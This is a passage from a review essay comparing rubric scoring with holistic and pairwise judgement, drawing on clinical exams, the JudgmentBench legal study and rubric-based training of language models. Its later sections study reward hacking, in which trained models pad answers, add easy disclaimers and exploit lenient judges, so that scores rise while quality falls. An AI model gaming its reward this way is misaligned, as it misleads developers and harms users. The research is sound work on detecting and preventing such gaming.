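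The same doubt applies to the family physicians in the 1999 study. Some may have conducted psychiatric interviews less often than the residents. Some questions they skipped may have been ones a careful doctor should ask even when the diagnosis seems clear. Examiners can also usually tell a practising physician from a student by age and manner, which could have raised the physicians' global ratings. Expertise does not guarantee good overall judgement either, since the severity ratings given by Einhorn's doctors failed to predict survival.

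Regehr and colleagues' evidence is stronger in this respect, because global ratings also predicted the quality of the finished operation better than checklists did. However, their candidates were residents, and the task was surgical technique. Nobody in these studies compared practising experts on modern key-feature checklists, with separate examiners for each form and an independent measure of how well the patient would have fared. Until somebody does, the low scores of 14 physicians on one old style of checklist are a good reason to distrust lists that reward thoroughness, but only weak evidence against checklists in general.

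### From interviews to written answers

In the contract case, Answer B lost a point for not saying where to send the termination notice. Like the physician's skipped questions, this detail was unnecessary given B's own analysis, because a company that shouldn't terminate yet has no notice to send. A rubric's author can avoid this penalty by making such criteria conditional on the recommendation or by leaving them out.

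Other omissions are more serious in writing than in an interview. A physician can rule out a disease without saying so and still treat the patient correctly, but if a lawyer's written advice leaves out a defence she rejected, the client can't tell whether she considered it. Readers of expert advice need some steps that the expert could skip in her own thinking, so a criterion that requires those steps may measure quality. Graders of written answers also have an advantage over OSCE examiners. If Chumley's two students had to explain their questions in writing, even a checklist could give credit for their reasons.

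Lists of decisive points are harder to write for open professional questions than for OSCE cases. Someone writing an OSCE case invents the patient and knows the diagnosis, so they can work out which questions point towards it. Someone writing a legal rubric often has no settled answer to work back from, and may overlook the accepted late deliveries, as the person who wrote answer A did.

The reliability figures apply only partly to judging a single answer. An OSCE is meant to measure a candidate's ability, so it matters whether someone who does well at one station does well at the next. A client with a single memo wants to know how good that memo is. For her, the relevant figure is agreement between raters, where checklists and global ratings were about equal. The global ratings' higher reliability across stations is mostly irrelevant to her.

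Time limits also constrain a clinical candidate more than an AI system. In a 15-minute interview, every routine question takes time that the candidate could have used for something better, even if the checklist score doesn't reflect that loss. An AI system can add another paragraph in almost no time, so it can cover every routine point as well as the decisive ones. Its answer may then get full marks on a checklist on which a hurried expert does badly, even though the reader has to find the important advice among everything else.

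## Experts scoring with rubrics compared with experts choosing between answers

Experienced professionals are the graders in JudgmentBench, whereas in the clinical studies they were often the candidates. Yang and colleagues had 51 practising lawyers score some AI-written legal answers with rubrics and choose between others in pairs. The researchers know of no earlier public dataset from a high-expertise field with both kinds of judgement from the same group of experts on the same tasks.

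### How JudgmentBench worked

The 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private collection that the legal AI company Harvey compiled in 2024. Sixteen concern business transactions and 14 litigation. One asks for a more client-friendly version of an indemnification clause, and another for counterarguments to a brief. Lawyers wrote a separate rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other lawyers reviewed the rubrics. Most criteria add points for substance, structure or style, while others subtract them for faults such as invented or irrelevant material.

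Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 versions of each answer at each of three levels. The researchers instructed it to make six attributes (analytical depth, precision, completeness, reasoning clarity, judgement and nuance) all excellent, all good or all intermediate. They deliberately kept the differences between levels small, so that choosing between answers would not be too easy. A lawyer with more than 30 years of practice thought the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work. When the researchers checked with GPT-5.4, it chose the excellent answer over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one over the intermediate one in 67 of 100.

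Eleven of the lawyers worked at two large US firms, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company. Their median experience was 10 years. Each lawyer went through the tasks in random order and alternated between the two methods. On a rubric task, she scored one answer from each level. On a comparison task, she saw all three pairs of such answers and had to pick the better answer in each. She never used both methods on the same task, so the task's rubric couldn't influence her choices. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons, or about 17 scores per level and 17 comparisons per pair of levels on each task.

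### Why the two measures look so different

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the intended better answer won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The first row is based on individual judgements, with a tie between rubric scores counted as half. Comparisons did better by about 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 19). For the second row, the researchers pooled all the judgements on each task, using the Bradley–Terry model for the comparisons and averages for the rubric scores, and then ranked the three levels. With three levels and no ties, the rank correlation is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, −0.5 if only one of the three pairs is in the right order, and −1 if the order is reversed.

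Pooling turns a modest advantage into a large one. Suppose 17 lawyers judge a pair independently and each has a 67% chance of being right. The chance that most of them are right is

$$\sum_{k=9}^{17}\binom{17}{k}\,0.67^{k}\,0.33^{17-k}\approx 0.93.$$

If each has a 54.2% chance, as with the rubrics, the majority is right only about 64% of the time. The actual results were close to this. Pooled comparisons put 82 of the 90 pairs of levels in the intended order (91%), and average rubric scores put 51 (57%). The rubric result was not statistically distinguishable from chance for any of the three kinds of pair.

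The calculation assumes that the lawyers' errors are independent and about equally likely on every task, and another figure from the study supports this. Two independent judges who are each right 66.9% of the time should agree in $0.669^2+0.331^2$, or 55.7%, of cases. In JudgmentBench, two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task agreed 55.3% of the time. If they had nearly always been right on some tasks and nearly always wrong on others, they would have agreed more often.

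The correlation of 0.908 therefore describes the pooled judgement of a panel. The win rate is more relevant to a client who asks one lawyer which of two memos is better, because that lawyer will depart from the intended order a third of the time. A developer who can pay for many judgements has more reason to care about the pooled result. Paying for more rubric scores would help little unless their average tends towards the intended order, and averages of 17 scores hardly did.

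Comparisons also take less time, at least for small sets of answers. Scoring two answers with the rubric takes one lawyer roughly nine and a half minutes, which is enough total time for five lawyers to make one comparison each. If their errors were independent, the majority of the five would be right about 79% of the time, compared with 54% for the one lawyer using the rubric. The advantage shrinks as the number of answers and possible pairs grows.

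### Where the rubrics lost the difference

Every lawyer who scored a task scored an answer at each of the three levels, so a strict lawyer lowered all three averages. Differences in severity, which Pollitt argues comparison cancels out, therefore can't explain the result. The loss must have come from the rubrics' criteria, the scoring or the way the points combine.

When the researchers compared answers at different levels on each criterion that awards points, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Even between the excellent and intermediate levels, the better answer got more points on 14.1% of criteria and fewer on 10.5%. With about 13 criteria in the average rubric, the excellent answer would score higher on about two and lower on between one and two. Different lawyers scored the two answers in most of these comparisons, so some of the differences only reflect how strict the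 scorers were. Many of the ties were on criteria that were met, or missed, at both levels. They can't be explained by answers reaching the maximum score, since total scores were spread over the whole available range.

The content of the criteria helps explain this. The researchers classified 84 criteria from five randomly chosen rubrics, and 67 (80%) matched one of the six attributes that the answers varied on. Most of those 67 concerned completeness, so the rubrics had far fewer criteria that could detect a difference in judgement or nuance, even though the instructions varied those attributes just as much. Nagl objects that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. He also argues that real answers differ in which issues they cover, which rubrics are good at recording, whereas the prompted answers got better or worse on everything at once.

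Scoring was noisy too. In the 206 cases where several lawyers happened to score the same answer, they agreed only moderately (0.442). The deductions mattered less for the lawyers. Without the deductions, average scores still put the excellent level above the good level in only 53% of tasks, and above the intermediate level in 63%, up from 57%.

When GPT-5.4 scored the answers with the same rubrics, its positive points captured much of the difference in quality, but subtracting the deductions cancelled it. Average positive points rose from 9.4 for intermediate answers to 9.9 for good and 10.3 for excellent ones, while average deductions grew from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent answers scored lowest. Without deductions, the proportion of tasks on which excellent answers outscored intermediate ones rose from 37% to 83%. The better answers were longer,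 and the rubric subtracts points for each occurrence of a fault, so they had more chances to lose points.

A rubric's author could instead fit the weights to choices between whole answers, as Go and colleagues did. *SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did the same for literature surveys in ten academic disciplines, using an AI model's choices instead of experts'. New weights might help the legal rubrics a little by giving more points to the few criteria that separate the levels, but they can't help where the answers tie.

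The low correlation of 0.150 is good evidence that these rubrics missed quality as the researchers constructed it, but not that every list would miss it. The researchers produced the differences in quality by raising or lowering six attributes, which they had named before Claude wrote the answers. If lawyers had rated each answer on those six attributes, the sum of their ratings might have recovered the order well, but the study didn't test this. Holists can reply that "judgement: excellent" is only a label, and that Claude had to draw on a great deal of unwritten knowledge to turn it into a memo. That is true, but a lawyer rating judgement from 1 to 5 would also draw on unwritten knowledge.

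In a further experiment, the researchers made answers that were strong on some attributes and weak on others, such as strong on depth but weak on precision. They paired answers averaging 1.5 on a three-point scale with answers averaging 2.5. GPT-5.4 chose the answer with the higher average in 58% of comparisons, while its rubric scores favoured that answer in 45%. The gap between methods was about as large as before. No lawyers judged these pairs, and one answer always had the better average, so the experiment doesn't settle cases like A and B.

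### How much of the preference was for length

The excellent answers were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons. The lawyers matched it in 66.9%, so they weren't following that rule. They also weren't much more likely to choose the better answer when the lengths differed more. But length could still have decided many close choices.

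To test this, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons based on pairs they had already judged. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the good or intermediate answer to be longer than the excellent one by about as many words as it had been shorter. The lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so they now chose the supposedly worse answer more often than not.

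The researchers interpret the drop with a simple model. Let $L$ be the advantage associated with being longer and $Q$ everything else that favours the excellent answer. Reversing the lengths changes the sign of $L$ and leaves $Q$ alone:

$$0.703=0.5+Q+L,\qquad 0.437=0.5+Q-L.$$

The solution is $L=0.133$ and $Q=0.070$. Length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage above chance (confidence interval about 44% to 94%). The model predicts that if the two answers were equally long, lawyers would choose the excellent one 57% of the time. A majority of 17 such lawyers would be right about 72% of the time, instead of 93%.

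That two-thirds of the preference may not all have been bias. An intermediate answer half as long as the excellent one has to roughly triple in length to exceed it by as much as it originally fell short. Some of what Claude added was probably useful analysis, so the rewritten answer may have been better than its label indicates. The model can't separate a lawyer's preference for long answers from a preference for their content.

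The researchers repeated only the comparisons after controlling for length, so the closeness of the resulting 57% to the rubrics' 54.2% doesn't show that the two methods are about equally good. Rubrics that mostly reward completeness probably favor longer answers too, and scoring the rewritten answers with them might have brought the win rate below 50%. Until somebody does this, the follow-up gives reason to doubt how well lawyers' choices track quality, but not to think that the rubrics track it better.

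The speed of the comparisons adds to this doubt. Judging from the reported differences and ratios in length, the three answers to a typical task totaled roughly 4,000 words or more, which would take at least 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Three comparisons took about six minutes, and three rubric scores took about 14. So the lawyers must often have skimmed when comparing answers, and skimming makes length and layout more influential. However, slower lawyers did somewhat better at comparisons than faster ones (70.8% against 64.9%), as one would expect if careful reading revealed real differences.

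The gap between the methods was even larger for AI graders. All eight models tested matched the intended order more often in comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 matched it in 89.0% of comparisons but only 46.5% of pairs of rubric scores. Its success in comparisons is weak evidence of legal insight, because a preference for longer answers would produce nearly perfect results on this test.

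### Results by experience

The most experienced lawyers gained the least from comparison, as measured by win rate. This is the opposite of what we would expect if comparison works because it lets experts use knowledge they can't put into a list.

| Years in practice | Lawyers | Win rate, comparisons | Win rate, rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4–7 | 14 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
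| 8–11 | 15 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12–15 | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16–19 | 3 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% | 50.6% |

Choosing between answers was about 19 percentage points better than scoring with the rubric for lawyers with four to seven years of experience, but only 5 points better for those with 20 or more. It helped at every level of experience, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it may be easier than scoring. This would explain why lawyers with less unwritten knowledge also benefited.

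The decline in the comparison column may be more important than the gap between the columns. Lawyers with 20 or more years of practice chose the answer from the higher level only slightly more often than chance. They may have judged less carefully, been less impressed by length, or had a different idea of quality from the one in Claude's instructions. If their idea of quality was different, the intended order is a poor standard for the people whose judgement matters most, and neither method's score against it is very informative.

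The least and most experienced groups are too small to support a firm conclusion, and the pattern also depends on the measure. After pooling, the advantage of comparison was smallest among the three least experienced lawyers, where the difference in rank correlation was 0.126, compared with 0.294 in the most senior group.

### Comparing answers and judging them whole

JudgmentBench changes two things at once. A lawyer with a rubric judges attributes one at a time and gives each answer a score by itself. A lawyer who chooses between two answers judges each as a whole and sees both. There are four possible combinations:

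| | Score for one answer | Choice between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole answer** | Overall rating | Comparative judgement |
| **One attribute at a time** | Rubric score | Choice of the better answer on each attribute |

The study compares lawyers scoring answers one at a time on separate attributes with lawyers choosing the better of two answers overall. The lawyers' better results when choosing might come from judging the whole answer, as holists would say, or from seeing two answers together. If they come from seeing two answers, supporters of attributes could get the same benefit by asking lawyers which memo is clearer, which is more complete and which shows better judgement, then adding up the results. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by also asking the lawyers to give each answer a single overall rating on its own.

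An experiment on paintings did collect both ratings and comparisons, for overall quality and for separate attributes. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings of flowers and birds, landscapes or figures. Five experts judged the 50 paintings in each category. They rated each painting from 1 to 5 on overall quality and on four attributes: brush technique, coloration, composition and artistic conception. They also compared pairs of paintings on the same five criteria, with ties allowed. The experiment produced 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons.

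The researchers measured agreement between experts with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 when all the experts rank the paintings identically and 0 when there is no agreement. It averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. For $m$ experts, without ties, the average rank correlation between two of them is

$$\bar r=\frac{mW-1}{m-1},$$

so with five experts the values correspond to correlations of about 0.74 and 0.62. Comparison produced more agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and scale. The exception was brush technique in figure paintings, where ratings were ahead by a negligible amount. The gain tended to be larger on more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

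So experts agreed more when they compared, even when they judged a single attribute. Some of the advantage in JudgmentBench therefore probably came from comparison rather than from judging whole answers. The problem of length also doesn't arise with the paintings, which have no word count.

Part of the advantage could come from how the study turned judgements into rankings. An expert who rates 50 paintings on a five-point scale must give many of them the same rating, whereas hundreds of comparisons can separate nearly all of them. Each expert also made 612 comparisons on each scale but only 50 ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements, so the extra data can't be the whole explanation. Comparison can also take longer than rating when there are many items. It was faster for three legal answers, but 612 comparisons of paintings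 must have taken far longer than 50 ratings.

The study is better evidence about how comparing differs from rating than about how attributes relate to overall quality. Experts can agree on both overall quality and attributes without their attribute verdicts adding up to the overall one. Agreement also doesn't show that the experts were right, although comparisons did slightly better than ratings on one partial check. The experts had discussed some of the paintings and sorted them into high, medium and low tiers. Given one painting from each tier, rankings based on comparisons put the three in the right order 92% of the time, against 86% for rankings based on ratings.

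Zhao and colleagues also found a use for ratings that comparisons can't replace. To put the comparisons on a fixed scale, the researchers chose as anchors some paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. They then converted each painting's latent score $q$ into a score between 1 and 5:

$$\hat s=1+\frac{4}{1+e^{-(aq+b)}},$$

with $a$ and $b$ chosen to fit the anchors. Two different ways of turning the comparisons into scores then differed by only 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without anchors. Lawyers could do something similar by agreeing that certain memos are safe to send to a client and others aren't, and placing new memos between them by comparison. Such a scale would still need reasons. Nagl points out that German examination law gives candidates a right to the essential reasons for their grade, which a bare preference doesn't supply. He considers anchored comparisons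 with a reason for each criterion an untested possibility.

### Results that favour rubrics

Other recent studies found that detailed criteria did as well as the alternative or much better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built RubricsTree, a hierarchy of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for AI systems that give personal health advice based on data from wearables and lab tests. A physician and eight health researchers and engineers developed it while reviewing about 4,000 real user questions. For each question, an AI model selects the relevant criteria, and another step checks the answer against them. The score is a weighted sum, with each heading's weight divided equally among the criteria under it.

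The researchers compared RubricsTree with an existing method in which an AI judge scores an answer on broad principles. Agreement with a panel of six people, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.876 for RubricsTree and 0.291 for the existing method. Agreement on individual verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.787 for RubricsTree and 0.431 for the existing method. RubricsTree agreed more closely with the panel on all four kinds of question, from interpreting health data (1.000 against 0.567) to explaining medical topics (0.657 against 0.304).

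This is a very large difference, but it concerns a different question from the one in JudgmentBench. AI models did the grading under both methods, and nobody compared two answers, so the result belongs in the left column of the table. It suggests that an AI judge matches people's verdicts better when it gets specific questions. Only one of the six people on the panel was a physician, and the panel overlapped slightly with the one that had written the criteria. More importantly, the researchers calculated kappa criterion by criterion, so the panel must have judged separate criteria. If the panel's overall scores were also totals of such verdicts, the ICC shows only that an AI model applies the criteria as people do, not that the criteria cover everything that makes health advice good. An expert's overall rating, given without seeing the criteria, would be a better test.

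Another experiment with RubricsTree doesn't depend on the panel. The researchers damaged the information available to the health system and checked whether the answer's score fell. When they replaced correct health data with plausible false values, RubricsTree gave a lower score in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of question, and the baseline in 49% to 58%. When they removed instructions, RubricsTree gave a lower score in 63% to 76% of cases and the baseline in 40% to 69%, a smaller difference. Many of RubricsTree's criteria concern whether an answer uses the person's own data correctly, so it should be good at detecting false data. The legal rubrics mostly checked whether an answer covered particular points, so they were poorly suited to detecting a loss of nuance. In both studies, a list's success depended heavily on whether its criteria covered what the researchers had changed.

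Nagl also describes a study by Cope and colleagues that comes closer to testing comparison using criteria. GPT-5 graded 205 student scripts from four final examinations at US law schools. Its grades correlated with the professor's at between 0.78 and 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, and at between 0.66 and 0.80 when it did not. Neither comparing scripts in pairs with the rubric nor scoring each element of the rubric separately improved the results further.

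The result counts against a general rule that comparison beats scoring, but it also offers little support for ever more detailed scoring. Knowing what the professor was looking for improved the grades. But those grades were judged against the professor's own, and if the professor used the same rubric, a grader with that rubric had an advantage it wouldn't have in predicting a client's verdict on a memo. Students' exam answers also usually vary more in quality than answers from a single capable AI model, which makes high correlations easier to reach. On the only question that a professor graded twice, the two human gradings were closer to each other than to GPT-5's, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

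None of these studies has lawyers compare two answers using a good list of criteria. Yang and colleagues suggest trying this, with the rubric guiding the choice but no points to add up. In the contract case, a lawyer who compared A and B in two minutes might miss the accepted late deliveries and choose A for its extra detail. A short list of things to check, including whether the company can still terminate, could prevent that mistake. She could then decide for herself how much a missing damages estimate matters.

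## What happens when models are trained to raise rubric scores

The studies so far tested rubrics on answers that already existed, so they can't show whether a rubric score is safe to use as a training target.

Suppose that answers differ in substance $x$ and padding $z$, that the rubric score is $x+z$, and that quality is really $x-0.5z$. If existing answers vary a lot in substance (a standard deviation of 1) and little in padding (0.2), and the two are unrelated, the score correlates 0.96 with quality, but only because padding varies so little. If a model then learns to add 3 units of padding, its score rises by 3 while the quality of its answers falls by 1.5. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the reward rises while the answers move away from what the developers wanted.

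### The training loop

The model writes several answers to the same question. A second model, the judge, marks each criterion in that question's rubric as met or not, and the weighted sum of the marks is the reward. Many studies use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards for that question:

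$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The algorithm then makes answers with a positive $\hat A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $\hat A_i$ less likely. If a model wrote answers A and B to the contract question, their rewards of 0.9 and 0.7 would become +1 and −1, and training would push the model towards advising the company to terminate at once.

The model writes its answer without access to the rubric, so it is uncertain which statements will score. Suppose that an additional statement has a probability $p$ of meeting a criterion worth $w$ points, and a probability $q$ of losing $d$ points because it is wrong or unwanted. Adding it raises the expected score whenever $pw>qd$. If the rubric rarely deducts points, nearly every addition raises the expected score.

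### Results in favour of rubric rewards

Training on rubrics often works. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with training on a judge's direct rating of each answer. The best rubric-based version achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, the medical test with physicians' criteria, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with fixed answers. The study also compared having the judge mark each criterion for a weighted sum with having it read the whole list and give one overall score. The overall score generally worked better, so the benefit of having criteria didn't depend on adding up separate marks.

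In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) turned each instruction into a checklist and used the checklists to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They compared this with other methods, including training on reward models, which give a whole answer one learned score. Only the checklists improved the model on all five benchmarks, with gains of 6 points on InFoBench and 3 on Arena-Hard. Several of the benchmarks test whether an answer follows detailed instructions, a task that suits checklists because the instruction already states most of what the answer needs.

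*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) mostly reports harm from this training, but it also found that training on a weighted sum of rubric scores raised a small model's average over seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6. In writing tasks, two judges that compared answers without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's answers.

### Errors by the judge

A model can raise its score because the judge marks criteria wrongly, or because the rubric rewards the wrong things even when the judge marks it correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, running the training in each field once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models then marked the same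 answers with the same rubrics, so any gap between the panel's score and the training score came from the marking.

At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the model had just begun to get credit for were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316.

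The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a requirement. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer implied or left unsupported, and in 29%, for something on the right topic that wasn't the required claim. Some of the strong judge's supposed errors may have been correct marks. In a separate check on other answers, it agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the panel members did.

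*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested judges more directly by deleting the content that a criterion required. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have checkups and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had another model remove everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When only generic statements were removed, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%, so removing the required content instead lowered them by only 11.1 and 25.2 percentage points.

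Developers can't see this problem in the training score, which keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that developers can measure without a better judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the model improved. With the weak judge, it stopped narrowing within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. A developer could therefore stop training when the gap stops narrowing.

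### Gaps in the rubric

A better judge didn't solve the second problem. In medicine, with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. When the same three models compared the answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7:

| Attribute | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
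| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while every other measure fell. With the weak judge, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong judge in the same analysis.

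A sum of the five attribute ratings would have detected the decline, because their average fell from 5.36 to 4.57. Excluding conciseness, the average still fell, from 5.27 to about 5.0. The result counts against these rubrics' long lists of specific points more than against adding up attributes in general. But the judges rated the attributes and overall quality in the same reply, so a halo effect may have made those ratings agree.

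Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as at least three symptoms, carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that require the answer to be true or to avoid something, such as inventing eligibility rules, carried 8.6%. Someone writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should mention, but can't list every way an answer could mislead or ramble. The checklists that favoured thorough medical students over experienced doctors had a similar bias.

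During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the first change added about 13.4 points out of 100 to the score and the second removed 0.2. Even if the trained model had failed every absence criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points and still scored well above its level before training. The model improved most on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which are among the easiest sentences to add. The share of these criteria it met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

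Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. As they met more presence criteria, they made more claims, including more false ones, but the proportion of false claims was almost unrelated to the number of those criteria met. The model seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. The correctness scale counts errors, so a long answer rates lower than a short one with the same error rate. Counting errors is reasonable because a patient may act on any of the claims, but the lower rating doesn't show that the model knew less.

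These findings are correlational, since the researchers did not retrain the model with a more balanced rubric to see whether the damage disappeared. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench questions. The researchers link the weaker effects there to HealthBench's better balance, as absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. But the judges who rated overall quality never saw those criteria, and the model had trained on the other rubrics, so the smaller decline must have another cause. Perhaps it was smaller because the answers became only 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times on the original questions.

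### Easy points and a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up rubric points. It argues that getting an emergency referral right and reminding a patient to drink water may earn the same points, although the reminder is much easier for a small model. A model that gets the referral wrong can make up the lost points with reminders, and training rewards it for doing so.

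The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and scored it in two ways. *Coverage* is its HealthBench score on criteria written for each question, which resemble the ones used in training. *Appropriateness* is its score on a much shorter list of criteria, about two per question, that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. One is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When someone wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Most of the decline in appropriateness came early. In a repeat of the training, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

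The incentive existed before any training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and checked how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points out of 100. Recommending a risky test that the patient didn't need added 0.3, and deleting the key recommendation subtracted 0.9. Merely rephrasing an answer changed the reward by 1.1, so the effects of adding the risky test and deleting the key recommendation were indistinguishable from noise.

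Their remedy, ProRubric, divides a question's criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the answer meets criterion $j$ with probability $p_j$, independently of the others, and the group has a share $W$ of the total weight, its expected contribution to the reward is $W\prod_j p_j$. Making criterion $i$ slightly more likely then pays at the rate

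$$W\prod_{j\ne i}p_j .$$

Suppose a model meets one critical criterion 20% of the time and two easy ones 90% of the time each. In an equally weighted sum, the same improvement on any of the three raises the expected score equally. If the three are instead grouped so that the model receives the weight $W$ only when it meets all of them, the expected score rises at a rate of $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ times $W$ for the critical criterion and $0.2\times0.9=0.18$ times $W$ for an easy one. Improving the critical criterion then raises the score 4.5 times as much as an equal improvement on an easy one.

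### Whether the list or the sum is at fault

The study also tested other rewards based on the same medical criteria. Each result below for a trained model is an average of three training runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
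| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum plus one new criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric plus the same new criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost under the weighted sum, which is good evidence that adding up separate verdicts caused some of the loss. Shorter answers alone didn't help. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either, but that was a small change. A critical criterion has to outweigh all the criteria that could make up for failing it, and these rubrics usually had around 30 criteria.

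But the sum can't be the whole problem, because appropriateness was still 17.4 points below the original model's when the judge read the entire list and gave one overall score. Partial credit within groups did about as well as all-or-nothing credit (36.3), so strict grouping isn't essential.

Changing the list of criteria helped about as much as changing the rule for combining them. The new criterion in the last two rows required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Adding it to the ordinary weighted sum recovered 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping did. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of changing the list, because the new criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria measure and had between a sixth and a third of the total weight. ProRubric also changes the list by giving each group a "failure clause", which names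 something that voids the credit, such as delaying urgent care. The original criteria often didn't mention these faults. Removing most of the clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points.

The appropriateness measure is also a normalised weighted sum. Summing scores on a short list of what physicians consider essential revealed damage that had raised scores on a long list of specific points. But nobody trained a model on the short list, and it might have failed under training too.

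Scoring errors also contributed. The researchers compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which graded the final answers, with a model from the same family as the training judge. On the physicians' criteria, the second model gave credit where DeepSeek did not in 27.5% of cases before training and in about 45% afterwards. The trained model had apparently learned to write answers that this family of judges overrates.

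The failures therefore come from the list of criteria, the scoring and the weighted sum, in proportions that depend on the setting. With a cheap judge, scoring errors are a major cause, and they grow as training continues. With a better judge, the list and the sum both matter, and each makes the other's effects worse. A missing penalty does more harm when points earned elsewhere can make up for the fault, and this compensation does more harm when the list is full of points that are easy to earn. The proportions also vary by field. In science, where the criteria demand real derivations, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. In writing, the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, and the researchers don't know why.

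Supporters of rubrics can also point out that, in the same study, the original model improved by imitating answers that had each scored highest on the rubric among six attempts. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3 and its HealthBench coverage to 35.1. A rubric may thus be safe for choosing among existing answers but harmful when a model optimises against it for hundreds of steps. However, the examples may have been better than anything this small model could write, in which case much of the gain came from the examples rather than the rubric.

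### Changing the reward during training

If a model exploits a fixed list of criteria, developers can vary the list during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns points only some of the time. At each step, they scored all the answers to a question on the same shortened list, so the scores remained comparable.

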